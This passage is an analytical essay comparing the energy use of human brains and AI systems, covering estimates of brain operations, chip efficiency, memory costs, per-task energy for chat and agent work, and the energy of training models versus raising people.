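*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) concludes that the brain is roughly 30 to 3,000 times (1.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude) more efficient than current AI hardware. The paper is mainly about how much machine thinking a civilisation could power, and it uses the brain only as a unit of measurement. It assumes that a brain performs 10^15 to 10^17 operations per second and that a chip sustains 10^12 operations per joule. These figures imply a slightly larger advantage of 50 to 5,000 times.

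To see where the disagreement with Olin-Ammentorp comes from, we can combine each estimate for the brain with different figures for chips. The table shows how many times as many operations the brain performs per joule, counting each synaptic operation as two chip operations:

| Estimate for the brain | Rubin, 4-bit peak | Sharma's assumed chip | B200, measured in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olin-Ammentorp | 0.5 to 5 | 7 to 70 | 44 to 440 |
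| Sharma | 3.6 to 360 | 50 to 5,000 | 310 to 31,000 |

Replacing the assumed chip with Rubin's peak performance reduces the brain's lead by a factor of 14. Replacing Sharma's estimate for the brain with Olin-Ammentorp's reduces it by a factor of 7 at the low end and about 70 at the high end. So the smallest claimed lead depends most on whether we use peak or sustained chip performance, while the largest depends mainly on how many operations we credit to the brain.

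Sustained performance is the better measure of chips at work, and Sharma's figure for it is generous compared with the B200 measurement. The estimate for the brain is harder to defend. Sharma says that 10^15 comes from counting only the spikes that cross synapses, but with 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, this requires an average of 1 to 10 spikes a second. The higher estimates also include activity inside a neuron's branches and the slower chemical signals around it.

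*Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) notes that a single digital multiply-and-add involves thousands of switching events. Counting the steps inside a neuron as separate operations, but a whole multiply-and-add as one, therefore biases the comparison in the brain's favor.

### Is a synaptic operation worth a multiply-and-add?

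In the simplest model of a neuron, a synaptic operation involves less computation than a multiply-and-add. A spike either arrives or doesn't, so the receiving neuron only has to add the synapse's strength to its running total, without multiplying. *Neuromorphic Decoding and Dynamical Image Reconstruction* (2026) uses standard energy figures for an older generation of chips, in which an addition takes 0.9 picojoules and a multiply-and-add takes 4.6 (a picojoule is 1,000 femtojoules). By that measure, a synaptic operation is equivalent to about a fifth of a multiply-and-add.

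A single multiply-and-add may also replace several spikes. Units in an artificial network output numbers such as 0.7, which researchers often compare to a neuron's firing rate. If a neuron needs five spikes to communicate its rate, each receiving synapse performs five operations where the artificial network performs one.

On the other hand, counting spikes leaves out the operations the brain avoids when neurons are silent. Most artificial networks multiply by every parameter in a layer even when the input is zero. A simulation that updated every synapse a thousand times a second would need 10^17 to 10^18 updates a second, about 1,400 times the number of spikes that arrive. *Neuromorphic Decoding* describes a network that reconstructs images from the signals of retinal cells and skips silent inputs. Working with spikes reduced its operations by a factor of 13.6 and the energy per operation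 by a factor of 5.1, for an estimated total energy reduction of about 70 times.

A chip could match the brain's operations per joule and still use far more energy, because it performs operations that a brain would skip. It could also use less energy if each of its operations replaced several spikes. To compare their total energy use, we need to know how many chip operations it would take to do what a brain does.

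### How much computing would match a brain?

Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), which he wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He found it plausible that, given the right software, 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second would be enough to match the brain's performance on cognitive tasks.

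The range covers four orders of magnitude because he multiplied three uncertain numbers. The number of synapses is uncertain by a factor of 10, and so is the average firing rate, which he put at 0.1 to 1 spikes a second. Together they give 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses each second. He then allowed 1 to 100 operations for each arrival. One operation is enough if a spike only adds a fixed amount to the receiving neuron's voltage. The upper limit of 100 leaves room for the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar's estimate that it takes 40 operations just to reproduce how a synapse's effect rises and fades over 20 milliseconds.

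Working out when each neuron should fire also takes computation, and Carlsmith estimated the same range for this. Updating 10^11 very simple artificial neurons every 10 milliseconds takes 10^13 operations a second. A classic model that follows the electrical currents across a neuron's membrane, updated every tenth of a millisecond, takes 10^17. Neuroscientists don't agree on which model is good enough, partly because they don't know what most circuits in the brain are for.

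Better recordings alone might not settle this. Carlsmith describes a 2017 experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording used common neuroscience methods to study a simulation of the 6502, a simple microprocessor. They could observe and change anything in it, and they found interesting patterns, but the methods failed to show how the chip processes information.

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second would be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, and guessed that 8-bit precision would do. That would take about 140 watts at Rubin's peak 8-bit efficiency, 1,000 watts at the efficiency Sharma assumes, and about 6,200 watts at the B200's measured efficiency. The brain uses about 20 watts, so it would be between 7 and 310 times more efficient. If 10^13 operations a second were enough, the chips would need 1.4, 10 and 62 watts respectively, and would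 be more efficient than the brain in the first two cases.

These numbers describe a machine that copies the brain's methods closely enough to work, and a better method might need fewer operations. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking how many bricks it would take to replace a steel bridge. By studying the steel bridge, we can learn that 100,000 bricks are enough, but we can't rule out a better design that uses half as many. The number of bricks also doesn't measure anything in the steel bridge, and for the same reason, dividing his range by the brain's 20 watts doesn't tell us how many operations per joule the brain performs.

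### Dendrites and learning

The strongest evidence for a much higher number comes from dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its signals. Dendrites can combine these signals in complicated ways before they reach the cell body, and a simple count of synaptic operations leaves out this processing.

In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron. They needed seven layers to predict it accurately, but a single hidden layer was enough when they removed the effects of one type of receptor from the neuron model. Carlsmith calculated that running the seven-layer network takes about 2 × 10^10 operations a second, so 10^11 neurons would need about 2 × 10^21.

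The brain can't be performing 2 × 10^21 operations a second in the way a conventional computer would. On 20 watts, the Landauer limit allows it to erase about 7 × 10^21 bits a second, or only three or four bits per operation, even if it used energy for nothing else. The large network may be an inefficient way to imitate a neuron. As Carlsmith points out, we might need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, but a hurricane can't necessarily do whatever a supercomputer can. A good test, proposed by Beniaguev and colleagues, would be to train a real neuron on a task that such a network can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits.

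A neuron's shape may also limit how much its dendrites can add to its operation count. If a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and then applies a 10-operation formula, it performs 1,010 operations. If it instead has ten branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and applies its own formula before the cell body combines the results, the total rises only to 1,120. Even with a separate formula for every input, the total would be about 11 times the original. But these figures assume that the model already processes every input at every time step. If it computes only when spikes arrive, while the branches need constant updating, Carlsmith thinks dendrites could raise the total 100-fold or 1,000-fold.

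In *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether branches make artificial neurons better at learning. They rebuilt an image-recognition network with branched neurons, keeping the number of parameters and amount of computation the same. The branches added little or no learning capacity, but the network could perform about as well with a quarter as many neurons, so it sent fewer results between layers. If real dendrites work similarly, their main benefit may be to reduce communication, and we shouldn't credit them with a huge amount of extra computation.

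Learning adds operations too. According to Carlsmith, the most common training method for artificial networks roughly doubles the computation, and a more elaborate model of synapses might multiply it by as much as 30. Growing new connections probably adds little because it happens slowly. In adult mice, only 3 to 5 percent of dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses form, appeared or disappeared over two weeks. Learning has to be counted for both the brain and the chip, and the B200 figure already includes the operations that adjust the model's parameters.

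### Fetching a number costs more than using it

Chips fall short of their peak efficiency in practice largely because moving data takes energy. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory takes 1.3 nanojoules, about 64,000 times as much. Newer memory uses less energy. *RPU* (2026) gives 3.44 picojoules per bit for HBM3e, a type of memory that sits beside the processor in recent AI accelerators. At that rate, fetching the same two numbers takes about 0.22 nanojoules, still 11,000 times the energy of adding them.

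For AI, it is more useful to compare the energy needed to fetch an 8-bit parameter with the energy needed to multiply by it. The fetch takes about 28 picojoules based on *RPU*, or 46 based on the 5.74 picojoules per bit in *LLMET* (2026). A digital multiply-and-add takes only 0.1 to 5 picojoules in the arithmetic circuits, according to *Predictive first-principles simulations*. A synaptic operation takes 0.03 to 0.29 picojoules, even if we attribute all of the brain's energy to synaptic operations. A fetch therefore uses as much energy as roughly 100 to 1,600 synaptic operations.

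This matters most when a language model is generating text, because the chip must reread the model's parameters for each new token. *Any-Rate* (2026) estimates that computation accounts for at most 0.2 percent of the energy per token in such a system, with reading from memory taking almost all the rest. Keeping data closer to the arithmetic units saves energy. *TokenJoule* (2026) reports that reading from the main memory of a modern AI chip takes about three times as much energy as reading from the cache that its cores share, and eight times as much as from the small memory inside each core. But large models don't fit in these smaller memories.

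Synapses store their own strengths, so a brain only has to move signals, and there are far fewer signals than strengths. If 1,000 neurons each connect to 1,000 others, there are a million synaptic strengths but only 1,000 signals to send. A chip that keeps its parameters in separate memory has to move all million parameters, which are most of the data it moves. The brain avoids this, but its axons still have to carry every spike, and Levy and Calvert found that this communication uses far more energy than the computation itself. *NeuroAI and Beyond* therefore overstates the advantage when it says that the brain's arrangement eliminates the energy needed to move data.

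Chips can spread the energy of a fetch over many operations by using each parameter many times before replacing it, for example by batching, which means processing many users' requests together. According to NVIDIA's specifications, a Rubin accelerator can read 19.2 trillion 8-bit parameters a second from its main memory and perform 8,750 trillion multiply-and-adds a second. To reach that peak, it has to use each parameter about 450 times per fetch. If it used each one only once, its arithmetic circuits would be busy about 0.2 percent of the time. An average synapse, at 0.7 spikes a second, is used only about once every 1.4 seconds, but it requires no fetches.

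## Does a person or an AI system use less energy for the same work?

Nobody knows how many chip operations it takes to do what a brain does, but we don't need that number to compare the energy a person and an AI system use to do the same task.

A fair comparison between a person and an AI system requires equally good results and must include the energy used in failed attempts. In *Energy per Successful Goal*, Panigrahy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) recorded an AI agent (a language model that works through a task in many steps, often using tools) solving a logic problem. Its first two attempts failed and the third succeeded. Each used about 160 joules, so the answer took 487 joules in total. Counting only the successful attempt would leave out two thirds of that energy.

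Over many tasks, the energy per success is the average energy per attempt divided by the success rate, so a system that uses little energy per attempt can still use a lot per success. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), one agent passed 8 of 111 runs. It used about 15 kilojoules per run on average, but 215 per success.

A model can also finish a task but get it wrong. Panigrahy and colleagues gave several models 30 conversations that each required a series of tool calls. One model, Granite 8B, finished all 30 but got none right, so we can calculate its energy use per finished task but not per correct one.

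### Joules per word

In *More than MACs*, Wilkie Olin-Ammentorp makes one of the simplest comparisons. People talk at about 200 words a minute, or 3.3 words a second, so a 20-watt brain uses 6 joules per word. Typical speaking rates of 100 to 300 words a minute give a range of 12 to 4 joules. He compared this with 12 language models from ML.ENERGY, a public benchmark that measures the energy graphics processing units (GPUs) use to run AI models. Assuming two tokens per word, the models used clearly less energy per word than people.

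While a person talks, their brain also sees, hears and keeps the body running. Olin-Ammentorp argues that the energy for these activities should count because they aren't optional. Counting only the extra watt or so that mental effort adds would lower the figure for a spoken word from 6 joules to 0.3, while counting a whole 100-watt body would raise it to 30.

More importantly, some words take much more thought than others. Someone who writes a careful report at 300 words an hour uses 240 joules of brain energy per word, 40 times as much as in conversation. A language model may likewise produce thousands of hidden tokens before it gives a one-word answer. Joules per word is therefore a poor metric for difficult work, though it is reasonable for fluent talk.

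### Sharing a model between users

The models in that comparison were also answering many requests at once. Batching let them share the energy of reading the parameters from memory. Olin-Ammentorp models the energy per token as

*E*(*b*) = (*mb* + *k*)/*b* = *m* + *k*/*b*,

where *b* is the number of requests in the batch, *k* is the energy needed to read the parameters once, and *m* is the extra energy for each request. Suppose *k* is 20 joules and *m* is half a joule. A lone user's token then uses 20.5 joules. With 10 requests in the batch, each token uses 2.5 joules, and with 100 it uses 0.7. Larger batches save little more, because the energy per token can't fall below *m*, and they make each user wait longer.

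Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, measured the energy use of a whole server, including its fans and power supplies, while it ran a model with 27 billion parameters. The server used 0.92 joules per token when 16 chat requests arrived every second, and about 30 when it worked on one maths problem at a time. At two tokens per word, that is about 1.8 joules per word for the chat requests and 60 for the maths problems. The server processed the chat requests in batches, but the workloads also differed, so batching may not explain the whole gap.

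When it was busy, this server used less than a third of the 6 joules per word that a talking person's brain uses, but it used ten times as much as the brain when it had only one request to work on. Olin-Ammentorp acknowledges that his result depends on batching (processing many requests together), whereas a brain is efficient without it.

Whether the comparison should include batching depends on the job. A data centre with many customers has an advantage because it can process their requests together, while a person can't hold 20 separate conversations at once. A robot working alone may have only one request to process at a time, and its chip would have to read all the parameters for that one request.

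### From chat answers to hard problems

Google has published the best measurement from a commercial service. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, found that the median text prompt to the company's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) in May 2025. This includes the servers' ordinary processors, machines kept idle for busy periods, and cooling, but not training, outside networks or the user's own device. Counting only active accelerators gives 0.10 Wh.

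A brain uses 0.24 Wh in 43 seconds, long enough to say 144 words. Bahi (2026) defines a short chat answer as 250 to 500 tokens, about 125 to 250 words, in *TokWatt*, a database of published estimates. A brain uses 0.21 to 0.42 Wh while saying that many words. The database's five estimates for the main commercial chat systems range from 0.24 to 0.42 Wh, so a person and an AI system use about the same energy on this metric. But the balance can shift quickly. Google reports that the energy use of its median prompt fell 33-fold in one year.

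Harder questions take more energy because reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested 86 models that anyone can download and found that turning reasoning on multiplied energy use by about 3.7 on average. On AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, the models that scored above 80 percent used between 1.5 and 50 Wh of GPU energy per correct answer, depending on the model and the hardware.

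A contestant's brain uses 60 Wh in the three hours allowed for 15 AIME problems. A student who solves five problems therefore uses 12 Wh per correct answer, and one who solves all 15 uses 4 Wh. The best models in the test used less energy per correct answer than a perfect contestant's brain, while the worst used several times as much as an ordinary contestant's. The models' figures leave out the rest of the computer. Luo and colleagues, who measured the whole server and ran one problem at a time, recorded 87 Wh per AIME problem, whether or not the answer was right.

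Such large differences between machines have little to do with silicon as a material. Across seven benchmarks, Yang and Armour compared each model with the one that used the least energy while scoring at least as well on the same hardware, and found differences of up to 27-fold. The choice of model can therefore largely determine the result of comparing a person with "AI".

The energy a model uses also depends on how it approaches a task. Panigrahy and colleagues ran a 30-billion-parameter model on a small desktop machine and gave it a school-level word problem. It got the right answer both when it answered directly and when it worked as an agent, producing a plan, two solutions and a final answer. The direct method took 142 joules above the machine's idle power, and the agent method took 853 joules. Including idle power, the totals were about 184 and 1,100 joules, which a brain uses in 9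 and 55 seconds respectively.

Agents used more energy per success in all 41 comparisons where both methods succeeded reasonably often. They did better on an exact calculation that a model could rarely do without tools. One agent with a calculator used 4 percent as much energy per correct answer as the same model without one.

### Agents that do office work

Longer jobs are a better test of human-like intelligence than single questions, but there are fewer measurements of them. Luo and colleagues had an agent work on 50 real software bugs, one at a time. It used 830 Wh per bug, as much as a brain uses in 41 hours or a whole body in eight. They don't give a success rate, so the energy per working fix could be higher. The agent used 63 times as much energy per token as the same server used when batching requests, because no other requests shared the parameters with it, it had to process a growing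 record of its own work, and the GPUs often sat idle while it ran tests.

In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) measured the energy use of AI agents under more favourable conditions. They used GDPval, a set of 220 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a profit-and-loss report for a concert tour. An AI judge compared each result with a human expert's work without being told which was which. The agents ran in batches of 20, and the energy figures cover GPUs, CPUs and memory, but not cooling or human review.

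The most capable model tested, GLM 5.2, used 119 Wh per attempt. The results by occupation imply that it matched or beat the expert about 58 percent of the time, so it used about 206 Wh per success. The experts took about 3.2 hours on average for the tasks where it succeeded. In that time, an expert's brain uses 64 Wh and the whole body uses 320 Wh, so the agent's energy use per success falls between the two.

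The experts also needed computers. A laptop that draws 30 watts uses 96 Wh in 3.2 hours, more than the expert's brain uses in that time. The expert's total is therefore 160 Wh for the brain and laptop, or about 415 Wh for the whole body and laptop. The agent's total would also rise if it included fans, power supplies and cooling.

The quality judgments are less reliable than the energy measurements. When human experts checked 32 of the comparisons, they agreed with the AI judge on 23. GLM 5.2 was also compared with experts who had used AI themselves and worked faster. It did about half as well against them, which would raise its energy per success to around 400 Wh.

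The choice of hardware made a large difference to energy use. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, used 143 Wh per task on eight GPUs and 44 Wh on one, though the eight GPUs finished only 22 percent sooner. Zeinali and colleagues valued each successful result at the expert's time multiplied by the typical wage for that occupation. By this measure, the model produced $68 of work per task on eight GPUs and $65 on one. GLM 5.2 produced $74 per task, so Qwen3.6-27B on one GPU produced most of that value with little more than a third of the energy.

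Outsiders have to estimate how much energy the best commercial agents use. Anthropic doesn't publish the energy its models use per token, as *WFDB-x* (2026) notes in its account of a 15-day software project that used 166 sub-agents. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and estimated the energy used at about 10 kilowatt-hours by one method and about 250 by another.

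The estimates differ mainly in whether they count rereading. For every token the agent wrote, it reread about 260 tokens of stored context, such as earlier messages and code. The lower estimate leaves this out. The higher one includes it, but nobody has checked its method against a power meter for such long contexts. If the engineer worked 40 hours a week, the brain used 8 kilowatt-hours at work and the whole body used 40. So the agent could have used about as much energy as the engineer's brain, or six times as much as the engineer's whole body. Vartziotis and colleagues estimate that starting each task with a fresh context would have saved about 60 percent, so much of the higher figure may reflect how people use the tool.

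### A seven-hour task

If an office task takes a person seven hours, the mental effort uses about 7 Wh of extra energy, at about 1 watt. The whole brain uses 140 Wh in that time, and the whole body 700 Wh.

An agent might use about 140 Wh per attempt at the same task. GLM 5.2 used roughly that much on engineering and architecture tasks, where the experts it matched had taken six hours on average. Bahi gives a similar figure of 150 Wh for a delegated task, but this is a single estimate based on token counts rather than metered power. Someone also has to check the result, which adds 0.5, 10 or 50 Wh per attempt, depending on the boundary, if it takes half an hour.

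The success rate matters more than the checking. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent managed 2.5 percent at the time. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for two other recent models. The table shows what these rates would mean for an agent that uses 140 Wh per attempt:

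| Energy per success (Wh) | Extra effort only | Whole brain | Whole body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 7 | 140 | 700 |
| Agent, 41.3 percent success | 340 | 363 | 460 |
| Agent, 21 percent success | 669 | 714 | 905 |
| Agent, 2.5 percent success | 5,620 | 6,000 | 7,600 |

If we count the whole body, the agent needs to succeed at least 27 percent of the time to use less energy than the person. If we count only the brain, the agent would use slightly more than the person even if it never failed. Including a 30-watt laptop in the brain-only comparison brings the totals much closer, raising the person's to 350 Wh and the agent's, at a 41.3 percent success rate, to about 400 Wh.

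These are illustrations, because the success rates and the energy figure come from different models and different tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 could easily use several times more than 140 Wh on a freelance project. The table also gives the person a perfect success rate because the professional's work is the standard. But professionals sometimes have to redo work, and their failed attempts use energy too.

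Dividing by the success rate also misleadingly implies that an agent will succeed if it keeps trying, when often the task is beyond its ability. When Zeinali and colleagues gave GLM 5.2 four attempts at each task, its energy use roughly quadrupled, but the value of its successful work rose by only 26 percent.

A more realistic plan is to let the agent try once and have a person do the work if it fails. The expected energy is then

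*E* + *C* + (1 − *p*)*H*,

where *E* is the energy of the attempt, *C* the energy of checking it, *p* the success rate and *H* the energy of a person doing the whole task. At 41.3 percent, this gives about 600 Wh for the whole body, compared with 700 Wh if the person does the task from the start. Counting only the brain, it gives 232 Wh instead of 140. An agent that fails more than half the time can therefore still save energy, but only if the person's body counts.

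Which energy we should count depends on the purpose of the comparison. To compare neural tissue with silicon, we should count the energy used by the whole brain, because much of what it uses at rest supports activity that thinking relies on. The rest of the body is more like a data centre's cooling and power supply, so we should count it if we count those. To learn whether giving work to a machine will reduce total energy use, we should count only the energy use that changes when the person stops doing the task.

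### Carbon and the person who goes on living

*The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI* (Tomlinson, Black and colleagues, 2024) is one of the first direct comparisons of people and AI on the same kind of work. It assigns each hour of writing an equal share of the writer's annual carbon footprint. By this method, AI emitted 130 to 1,500 times less carbon per page than a human writer and 310 to 2,900 times less per image than a human illustrator.

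A person's annual footprint includes heating, travel and food, and these emissions continue whether the person or an AI system writes the page. The AI system's emissions are added to the person's, unless writing the page would have used more energy than whatever the person does instead. The ratios are therefore a poor guide to how much carbon someone would save by using AI.

But AI can use less energy even if we count only the writer's laptop and not the writer's body. Suppose a page takes half an hour to write on a 30-watt laptop. The laptop uses 15 Wh, while a short chat answer of similar length uses about 0.34 Wh, by Bahi's figure. The laptop would use that much in 41 seconds, so typing the request and reading the answer could easily take more energy than producing the text. If the person then spends half an hour rewriting the page, the saving disappears.

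When people have to fix an AI system's output, a comparison at equal quality must count that work too. *Comparative Analysis of Carbon Footprint in Manual vs. LLM-Assisted Code Development* (2025) compared solving programming-contest problems by hand and with a language model. The model couldn't fully solve half of the problems, so the comparison included the time people spent giving it hints and adding the missing parts. Using the model produced 20 to 44 times as much carbon as working by hand.

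These two results disagree about whether a person or an AI system uses less energy, and even the least extreme figures from each differ by a factor of about 2,600. This is partly because contest problems are much harder for a model than a page of ordinary prose. The contest result is from 2025, and coding agents have improved greatly since. A model that solved every problem without help would save the energy used for hints and repairs, but it might use far more on reasoning.

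## How much energy does it take to train a person or a model?

Most comparisons of people and AI on the same task leave out the energy used to train them. Sam Altman of OpenAI raised this at an Indian Express event in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak*. The interviewer had asked about ChatGPT's water and electricity use. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*, reports that Altman dismissed the water claims but thought the electricity question was fair, and said the world needed to move quickly to nuclear, wind or solar power.

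Altman complained that people count the energy used to train a model but forget that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human". He mentioned 20 years of food, and the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived. But he said the fair comparison was between the energy a trained model and a grown person each use to answer a question, which leaves out training on both sides. He thought AI had probably caught up on that measure.

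Many of the objections were moral. eWeek's *Sam Altman Calls AI Water Usage Claims ‘Totally Insane’* quotes Sridhar Vembu, a co-founder of the software company Zoho, who said he did not want people to equate technology with human beings. The One Foot Tsunami blog post *More Robotic Than the Robots* (2026) says in response that training humans is "rather the point of our existence".

Matteo Wong made two factual objections in *Sam Altman Is Losing His Grip on Humanity* (The Atlantic, 2026). The first is that brains use significantly less energy than even efficient models do on simple queries. This is doubtful, since the median Gemini prompt uses only as much energy as a brain does in 43 seconds. Wong's better objection is that the worry about AI is its contribution to climate change, and the gas turbines at new data centres add to that in a way that human evolution does not. Children also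 grow up whether or not anyone trains a model, so training uses energy in addition to what they use.

Over the first twenty years of life, or about 175,000 hours, a 20-watt brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours (MWh) and a 100-watt body uses about 17.5 MWh. Both figures are rough, because a small child's body uses less than 100 watts and the brain takes a larger share of that energy.

### From GPT-3 to Grok 4

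Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took over 1,000 MWh, according to *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2023). 57 human bodies use 1,000 MWh in 20 years.

Training runs have since become far larger. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that xAI used 310 gigawatt-hours (GWh), or 310,000 MWh, to train Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. Epoch AI starts with 246 million hours of work by NVIDIA H100 chips, which draw up to 700 watts each. It multiplies their maximum energy use by 2.03 to include other computing hardware and by 1.2 for cooling and power losses, then takes three quarters of the result because the equipment rarely draws full power. The number of chip-hours is the least certain figure, since Epoch AI inferred it from xAI's often vague statements about Grok 3 and Grok 4.

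If the estimate is right, training Grok 4 took as much energy as 17,700 human bodies, or 88,600 human brains, use in 20 years. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computing used to train leading language models grows fivefold each year. Epoch AI also reports that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips improves by 40 percent a year. If both trends held, a training run one year after Grok 4's would use 5/1.4, or about 3.6, times as much energy. That is 1,100 GWh, though companies may well have trained their 2026 models with less.

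People and models look much closer in *More than MACs*, where Wilkie Olin-Ammentorp equates the energy of 25 years of human life at 100 watts, about 22 MWh, with that of training a model with 10 billion parameters. He counts the whole body because people also use it to gather the information they learn from. He still sees an extreme divide, because the person has at least 10,000 times as many synapses as the model has parameters.

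But the number of synapses or parameters doesn't measure skill, and a model of that size can't do most of what a 25-year-old can. Its training energy also grows in proportion to the amount of text it is trained on. If chips sustain a trillion operations per joule, as Sharma assumes, 22 MWh would be enough to train it on about 1.3 trillion tokens. Grok 4 is a better match for a skilled adult, but its training covered far more subjects than any one person studies.

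### What else to count

Raising a child takes more energy than the child eats. Epoch AI's figures for the United States, 94 quadrillion British thermal units a year for 340 million people, work out to 81 MWh per person per year. Twenty years of that is 1,620 MWh, which includes farms, schools and hospitals but also plenty that has nothing to do with children. For a middle estimate, suppose that producing and delivering food takes ten times as much energy as the food contains:

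| What counts for one person, over 20 years | Energy (MWh) | People who use as much as Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | 3.5 | 88,600 |
| Body | 17.5 | 17,700 |
| Body and food production | 193 | 1,600 |
| Average share of US energy use | 1,620 | 190 |

Teachers add very little if we count only the energy their bodies use. A teacher who works 1,000 hours a year for 13 years with 25 pupils uses about 52 kilowatt-hours per pupil, which is what one body uses in three weeks. Heating the school probably takes more energy per pupil.

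The estimate for Grok 4 is also incomplete, because it covers only the final training run. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that final runs made up less than a quarter of the spending on computing for research and development at OpenAI and at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. According to Epoch AI, the rest went to things like experiments, generating training data and basic research. If xAI was similar and its energy use followed its spending, developing Grok 4 took at least 1,240 GWh, and every number in the last column should be at least four times as large. But some of those experiments will also have helped with later models, so the energy they used shouldn't all be counted toward Grok 4.

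Counting everything a company's computers do would greatly overstate the energy used for training, because they also answer users' questions. OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. If capacity grew steadily and the computers ran at full power, they used about 3,500 GWh in 2024.

Chips take energy to make, but they outlast a single training run. If an H100 works for four years, training Grok 4 used the equivalent of about 7,000 chips' full working lives. Manufacturing would add 10 percent to the total only if each chip took 4.4 MWh to make, a quarter of what a human body uses in 20 years.

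Counting the energy people used to produce the training text could add much more to a model's total. Suppose a training set has 10 trillion tokens, or about 5 trillion words. People's brains would use 8 GWh to say them in conversation. To write them carefully, at 300 words an hour, they would use 333 GWh, which is more than the estimate for Grok 4's final training run. But people wrote most of this text for other people, and students learn from books too, so we would also have to add a share of this energy to the total for training a person.

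### Does evolution count as training?

Like Altman, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has brought up evolution. Wong reports that he had recently likened the training of AI models to both human evolution and everyday learning. The comparison has some merit, because evolution gives animals a head start. Zador and colleagues point out that animals have most of the skills they need at birth or can learn them from little experience, whereas a new neural network usually starts with random parameters.

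Counting evolution in full gives a far larger figure than any of the others. If the 100 billion people Altman mentioned lived for 30 years on average, at 100 watts, they used 2.6 billion GWh. That is over eight million times as much as Grok 4's training, and it leaves out every earlier animal. But evolution produced all 8 billion people alive today. Divided among them, the total is about 330 MWh each, and the share will fall as later generations inherit the same genes.

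Evolution also contributed to AI models, because it produced the people who designed them and wrote their training text. A comparison that includes evolution's energy use in the total for a person must therefore include it in the total for a model.

It is also unclear whether evolution did the same job as training. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of up to two bits each, or 750 megabytes at most. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain's synapses store 59 to 590 terabytes, at least 78,000 times as much. The genome is therefore too small to specify the strength of each synapse, though it can specify how to grow a brain that learns well. In that respect, evolution is more like the research behind a model's design than the training run that sets its parameters.

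We should count the energy used by human evolution and by the research behind Grok 4 if we want to know how much it took to produce the first skilled person or model, but not if we want to know how much it takes to produce one more. Raising another child doesn't require repeating evolution, and training the same model again doesn't require repeating the research.

### Spreading training over many answers

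A model needs training only once, however many questions it answers. The energy used for each task is

energy per task = training energy / number of tasks + running energy.

Tom's Hardware reports that ChatGPT receives 2.5 billion requests a day. If a model that took 310 GWh to train handled all of them for a single day, training would add 124 watt-hours (Wh) to each request. Spread over a year of requests, it would add 0.34 Wh. Coincidentally, Altman said in June 2025 that running an average ChatGPT query also takes 0.34 Wh, so the total would be 0.68 Wh. Ostrovsky estimates 0.6 Wh for a free chatbot's reply to a 100-word message, including a share of development.

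Training makes up a smaller share of the total energy when each answer takes more. The University of Rhode Island's AI lab estimated that GPT-5 uses just over 18 Wh per query, and adding 0.34 Wh for training would raise that by only about 2 percent.

The energy used to raise a person is spread over far fewer tasks than the energy used to train a model. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years works 80,000 hours. Dividing the 17.5 MWh used during upbringing by those hours gives 219 Wh per working hour, more than twice the 100 Wh that the body uses during that hour.

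We can now work out how many answers a model has to give before it has used less energy in total than people would have. Take an answer that needs 0.24 Wh of running energy, like Google's median prompt, and suppose a person would take 43 seconds to give it:

| What counts for the person | Energy per answer (Wh) | Answers needed to break even | Time at ChatGPT's traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain only | 0.24 | no number is enough | never |
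| Brain, with upbringing | 0.77 | 590 billion | 8 months |
| Body only | 1.2 | 320 billion | 4 months |
| Body, with upbringing | 3.8 | 86 billion | 5 weeks |

In the first row, the model and the brain use the same energy per answer, so the model never offsets the energy used to train it. Counting all research and development would make the periods in the other rows at least four times as long. Eight months would become more than two and a half years, by which time the company may well have replaced the model with a newly trained one.

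Longer jobs need fewer repetitions to make up for the energy used in training. In the earlier example of a seven-hour office task, an agent that succeeded 41.3 percent of the time used 240 Wh less per success than a person's whole body. At that rate, it would make up for 310 GWh of training after 1.3 billion successes. People would need about 4.5 million working years to do the same work.

### Mortal computation

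A company can spread the energy used in training over so many answers because it can run the same model on thousands of machines. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argued in 2022 that computers use a lot of energy to make this possible. A digital program has to give the same result on every chip of the same type, so the circuits must keep every 0 and 1 distinct, even though no two transistors are exactly alike.

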